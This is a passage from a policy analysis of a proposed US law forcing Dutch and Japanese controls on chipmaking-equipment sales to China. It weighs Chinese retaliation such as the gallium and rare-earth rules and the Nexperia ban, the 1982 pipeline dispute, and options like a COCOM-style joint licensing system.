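Dutch officials can't count on the same recovery. American companies lost sales to particular fabs but kept the rest of the Chinese market, whereas the act would stop sales of immersion machines, ASML's main product in China, to every Chinese-owned fab. ASML couldn't make up the lost sales by selling these machines to 28-nanometre chipmakers there. Tokyo Electron would be affected more like the American companies, since it could still sell ordinary etching and deposition machines to fabs that the act doesn't name.

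### What China has done in return

China has used its control of raw materials several times since 2023. Much of this had causes other than chip controls, though commentators often count all of it as retaliation for them.

| Chinese measure | What came before it | Link to equipment controls |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls | Probable |
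| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, December 2024 | American chip rules issued the day before | Direct, but aimed only at the United States |
| Export licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | American tariffs | None |
| Wider controls on rare earths, October 2025 | Trade conflict, including the Affiliates Rule | Partial |
| Ban on exports by Nexperia's Chinese operations, October 2025 | Dutch intervention in the company | Indirect |
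| Ban on dual-use exports for Japan's military, January 2026 | Dispute over Taiwan | None |

China's 2023 export controls on gallium are the most likely case of retaliation against the Netherlands and Japan. China announced them on 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its order and three weeks before Japan's rules took effect. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in radar and power chips. The Chinese commerce ministry said it was protecting national security and named no country, so the timing is the only evidence of retaliation. The controls required licences but did not stop the trade, and China went on to buy more from ASML than ever.

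China went much further with its rare earth rules of October 2025. It claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and set case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This copied the American method of controlling foreign products based on what they contain. China suspended the rules a month later as part of its truce with Washington, but could reinstate them.

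#### Nexperia and Japan

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War law on the supply of goods to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying that its Chinese chief executive was endangering European production. China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company packages most of its chips. Honda and other carmakers had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

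The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List, and court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the same restrictions. The dispute was about ownership of a company and had nothing to do with lithography, but it is relevant to the MATCH Act because Dutch ministers learned from it how quickly China can hurt European industry, and that the damage may fall on companies with no part in the dispute.

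Japan's recent dispute with China began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China discouraged travel to Japan and in January banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. A day later it opened a trade investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking. China did not take these steps in response to METI's equipment controls, but they could still affect whether Japan tightens those controls. Japan might hold back to avoid provoking China further, or it might conclude that restraint brings no benefit.

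#### The new Chinese law

China has prepared a more direct response to the act. On 7 April 2026, five days after the House bill appeared, the State Council issued regulations against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign states. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the regulations provide for a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws, and that China's countermeasures may also apply outside China. IO+ reports that, under decrees adopted this year, foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

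The Chinese commerce ministry said in April that the MATCH Act would seriously disrupt trade and that China would take "necessary measures", according to Ma. Stan reports that ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament about retaliation. The company could have to either withdraw its engineers, which might break Chinese law, or leave them in place, which would break American law.

China's regulations may apply differently depending on whose rule ASML was obeying. China would have difficulty calling a Dutch licence requirement for Dutch exports extraterritorial, because it is ordinary national law, but an American order to a Dutch company is exactly what the regulations describe. ASML would therefore probably be safer if the Netherlands adopted the controls itself, although China could still punish the Dutch state by other means. This gives the Dutch government a reason to settle before the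 deadline and avoid the act's fallback.

The Dutch government has kept talking to Beijing. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited on 25 November, the day before the debate in parliament, and the two countries issued a declaration reaffirming their dialogue on export control. Ma presents this as a sign of shared interests, but it may equally be a precaution on the Dutch side.

China has a strong reason not to retaliate against ASML itself. ASML is by far China's largest supplier of modern lithography machines, and Nikon's lithography business is probably too small to replace it quickly, so punishing ASML would hurt Chinese fabs. China is more likely to retaliate as it did over Nexperia, by restricting materials or parts that some other European industry needs.

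### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Opponents of the act often cite the best-known attempt to force allies to follow U.S. controls on technology exports, which failed. In 1981, several Western European countries were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law that December, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the project. European companies could still build the compressor stations, partly with American designs and parts.

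On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. European governments were furious, and France legally compelled Dresser France, an American-owned company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid John Brown, an engineering firm that built turbines with parts from General Electric, to comply with the order. Washington cut the companies off from American goods, but the deliveries continued, and gas was flowing by 1984. Reagan had lifted the sanctions in November 1982 in return for an allied promise to study tighter controls on trade with the Soviet Union, though France immediately denied that it had agreed to anything.

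Reagan applied a double standard then as well. Six weeks after extending the ban, he prolonged an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union. European leaders noticed that he let American farmers keep the trade with Moscow that he denied to European engineers, much as Sjoerdsma has noticed Nvidia's sales to China.

The comparison fails in some important ways. ChinaTalk points out that European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their national interest because it would reduce their dependence on oil-exporting countries, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. Sjoerdsma, who has called ASML's business part of the core of the Dutch economy, would dispute this, but losing some of one company's sales is less serious than losing a source of heating. The allies also agree with Washington about much more than they did in 1982. They already restrict most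 of the same machines, and the argument is over how much further to go.

American leverage has also changed since 1982, when the French company Alsthom could make the critical turbine parts under an existing licence. ASML could not quickly replace the light sources it makes in San Diego, and it sells most of its best machines to chipmakers that themselves depend on American customers. If Washington cut off parts, European governments could order ASML to keep supplying China, but ASML would still lack the parts. However, the United States needs ASML's machines, whereas it did not need John Brown's turbines.

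Pressure seems to have worked better in another case. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. When the sale came to light in 1987, Congress was outraged, and it later banned the company's products for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. But Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law and a rule that all the allies had accepted. American pressure made Japan enforce an existing commitment, which asks much less of a country than making a new one.

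Congress believes that allies have not kept their promises, as in the Toshiba case, while the Dutch think the United States is rewriting the rules, as it did in the pipeline dispute. The terms of the 2023 agreement would help to show who is right, but the governments have not published them.

Even if the allies gave in, they might cooperate less afterwards. ChinaTalk doubts that this would be a serious problem, since the alliances have survived American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. But this may underrate the kind of help that export controls require. A resentful government would still be an ally in a war, but it might be slow to trace a missing machine or question an exporter, and American officials can't do either for it.

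### Alternatives to compulsion

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains that includes Japan, in June 2026. According to Darroch, the Dutch government hoped that joining would show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Congress pursued further restrictions anyway, so general cooperation evidently won't settle the dispute over immersion machines and servicing.

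The United States could pay allies for the sales they give up, or offer them something else, such as lower tariffs. If ASML lost 16–17% of its profits, making up the loss would cost more than €3 billion a year at late-2026 profit levels. Congress would be reluctant to pay that to one of the richest companies in Europe after giving Lam Research and Applied Materials nothing. Paying ASML also wouldn't help the likely victims of Chinese retaliation, as the Nexperia case showed. Promising to share stockpiles of gallium and rare earths if China cut off a partner might cost less, and it would address the fear that Toyota expressed in 2024.

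From 1950 to 1994 the United States, its European allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM. A member that wanted to export listed goods to a communist country needed the consent of all the others. A similar joint licensing system for chipmaking equipment would stop a Chinese buyer from taking to Nikon an order that the Dutch had refused. It would also bind the United States, which could no longer approve the sale of an etching machine to a Chinese fab if Japan objected.

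For that reason Washington would probably resist it. A president who wants to trade export licences for Chinese concessions would not give The Hague a veto. The Dutch might hesitate too, since they have spent the past year insisting that each country decides for itself. A weaker version would be easier to accept. Each government would tell the others about refusals and consult them before approving an equivalent sale, as EU members already do among themselves, but would still make the final decision itself.

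The three governments could replace their unwritten understanding with a standing written agreement that specifies which machines, parts and services each will restrict, how strictly, and what happens when one of them changes its policy. Germany would need to take part because Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's lithography machines. The governments have already shown that they can agree on technical details. In 2024, while Russia was blocking changes to the Wassenaar list, they and several others adopted matching control-list entries for some equipment.

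The Centre for European Reform favours a negotiated deal between the EU and the United States and thinks the timing is good because European governments have become warier of China. It advises those governments to reject the act's unilateral approach but expects similar bills to follow if this one fails. The prospect of more bills is a better reason for the Dutch to negotiate than the deadline.

Any agreement would still face the problem that kept the 2023 terms secret. Publishing the terms would show China exactly what each country had promised, but keeping them confidential would leave Congress unable to check whether the allies were keeping their word. The governments could publish the list of controlled goods in country-neutral language and share the licensing policy with legislators in private. Dutch and Japanese ministers would then have to accept more American scrutiny of individual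 decisions than they do now, and the United States would have to accept scrutiny from them in return.
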